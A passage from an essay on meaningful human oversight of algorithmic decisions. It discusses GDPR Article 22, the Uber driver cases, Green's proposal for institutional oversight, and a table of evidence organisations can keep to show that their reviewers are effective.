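He starts from evidence that people are generally bad at judging when to follow an algorithm and when to override it. Yet the policies make human oversight the condition for using a questionable algorithm. An agency can meet that condition by appointing someone, which reassures the public without making the algorithm safer. Officials may then adopt a tool they would otherwise have had to reject. If it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error, so the policies create what Elish calls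 a moral crumple zone.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. The agency therefore bears the burden of proof before anyone is harmed, whereas under Article 22 the Uber drivers had to go to court after losing their accounts.

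The Dutch authority shares part of this concern. Its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns of "tunnel vision", where an organisation can focus so much on whether a person is meaningfully involved that it overlooks whether the decision is unethical, or whether it should use an algorithm at all.

There are good reasons to keep the rules, though. Article 22 gave the drivers grounds to challenge how Uber had used its reviewers, and three of the drivers won. If it had been repealed, Uber could still have run the fraud software, but without reviewers and without having to justify that choice under Article 22. Evidence gathered in advance also can't cover everything that happens later, such as a new kind of fraud or a driver with an unusual explanation, so someone still has to be able to change individual decisions.

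Green's evidence also covers supervision as it is usually done, and it can be done better. Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts, and their results suggest that a rule requiring supervisors to have the right information could do some good. Green's alternative has drawbacks as well, because small agencies may lack the staff to run a proper test, and a public review can become a formality too. His approach also suits government better than business, since the public doesn't vote on which recruitment software a private employer buys.

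In the 2021 judgment, a description of human review was enough to protect the system from closer examination, which is what Green fears. The 2023 judgment shows that a court can demand more under the same rule. The most useful change would therefore be to keep the rule but give organisations credit for a supervisor only once they have evidence of what the supervisor does. The ICO goes some way towards this by requiring employers to treat a decision as automated, and provide the safeguards, if the human involvement isn't meaningful.

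### A file of evidence

An organisation should be able to produce the items below for any system that makes or recommends significant decisions about people. No single rule requires all of them, but each addresses a gap that a court or regulator has identified or something the rules leave untested.

| Evidence | What it should show | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Map of decisions | Every point at which the system changes someone's position, including temporary blocks, and whether a person acts before it takes effect | The AP's 2026 fine against Uber |
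| Reasons for using the system | Why an algorithm is suitable for this decision, what the alternatives were and how Article 22 applies | Green; the AP's 2024 advice, which puts Article 22 in the data protection impact assessment |
| Reviewers' records | Names, qualifications, training on this system and hours worked | The 2023 Uber judgment; Article 26 of the AI Act |
| Authority to disagree | A written power to change the result, with recent examples of reviewers using it | Article 22A; Article 14(4)(d) |
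| Case records | What each reviewer opened, what they considered besides the score and why they decided as they did | The 2023 Uber judgment; SCHUFA |
| Contact with the person | When the organisation asked for their side, what they answered and whether it changed anything | The driver whom Uber interviewed |
| Numbers of changed decisions | How many cases ended differently after review, with examples | The missing figures in the 2023 Uber judgment |
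| Results by group | Time, overrides and catch rate for each score band | The ICO's green and red candidates |
| Test results | Seeded errors, blind second reviews and stop drills, including the failures | The untested parts of Article 14; Green |
| Provider's instructions | The supervision measures left to the deployer, and who carries out each one | Articles 14(3) and 26 |
| Explanation for the person | The main factors and their weight, in language that lets them check the decision | The Ola and 2023 Uber judgments |
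| Plan for automated decisions | The legal basis and the safeguards, for every decision without meaningful involvement | Article 22 of the GDPR; Article 22C in the UK |

The Dutch authority's final guidelines, published in July 2025, support several of these items. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. The guidelines also cover interface design and the timing of the review. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes their purpose as making decisions more careful and reducing unintended exclusion or discrimination.

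The case records matter most and are the easiest to fake. Written reasons can be as empty as the compulsory notes in the claims office. Automatic software records, such as which documents a reviewer opened, are harder to fake. The organisation should collect only the data it needs and tell reviewers about it.

A convincing record for one of the three Uber drivers whose claims succeeded might have read as follows. The software flagged 14 trips as suspected cancellation fraud. A reviewer with two years' experience opened the trip data and messaged the driver, who replied that a faulty phone had caused the cancellations. The reviewer checked this against the phone's error reports, found that they explained three of the trips, and recommended closing the account because of the other 11. A second reviewer reached the same conclusion before seeing the first one's recommendation. This record would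 let a court see what the reviewers contributed and let the driver dispute it, though it wouldn't prove fraud.

The organisation also has to decide how long to keep the file. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but disputes can last much longer. The Uber drivers' appeal took until 2023, and the AP's fine in 2026 covered conduct going back to 2018. Data protection law doesn't allow an organisation to store everyone's records indefinitely in case they are needed. The organisation can keep the full record while a person can still bring a claim, and afterwards keep only the test results and totals, which don't need to identify anyone.
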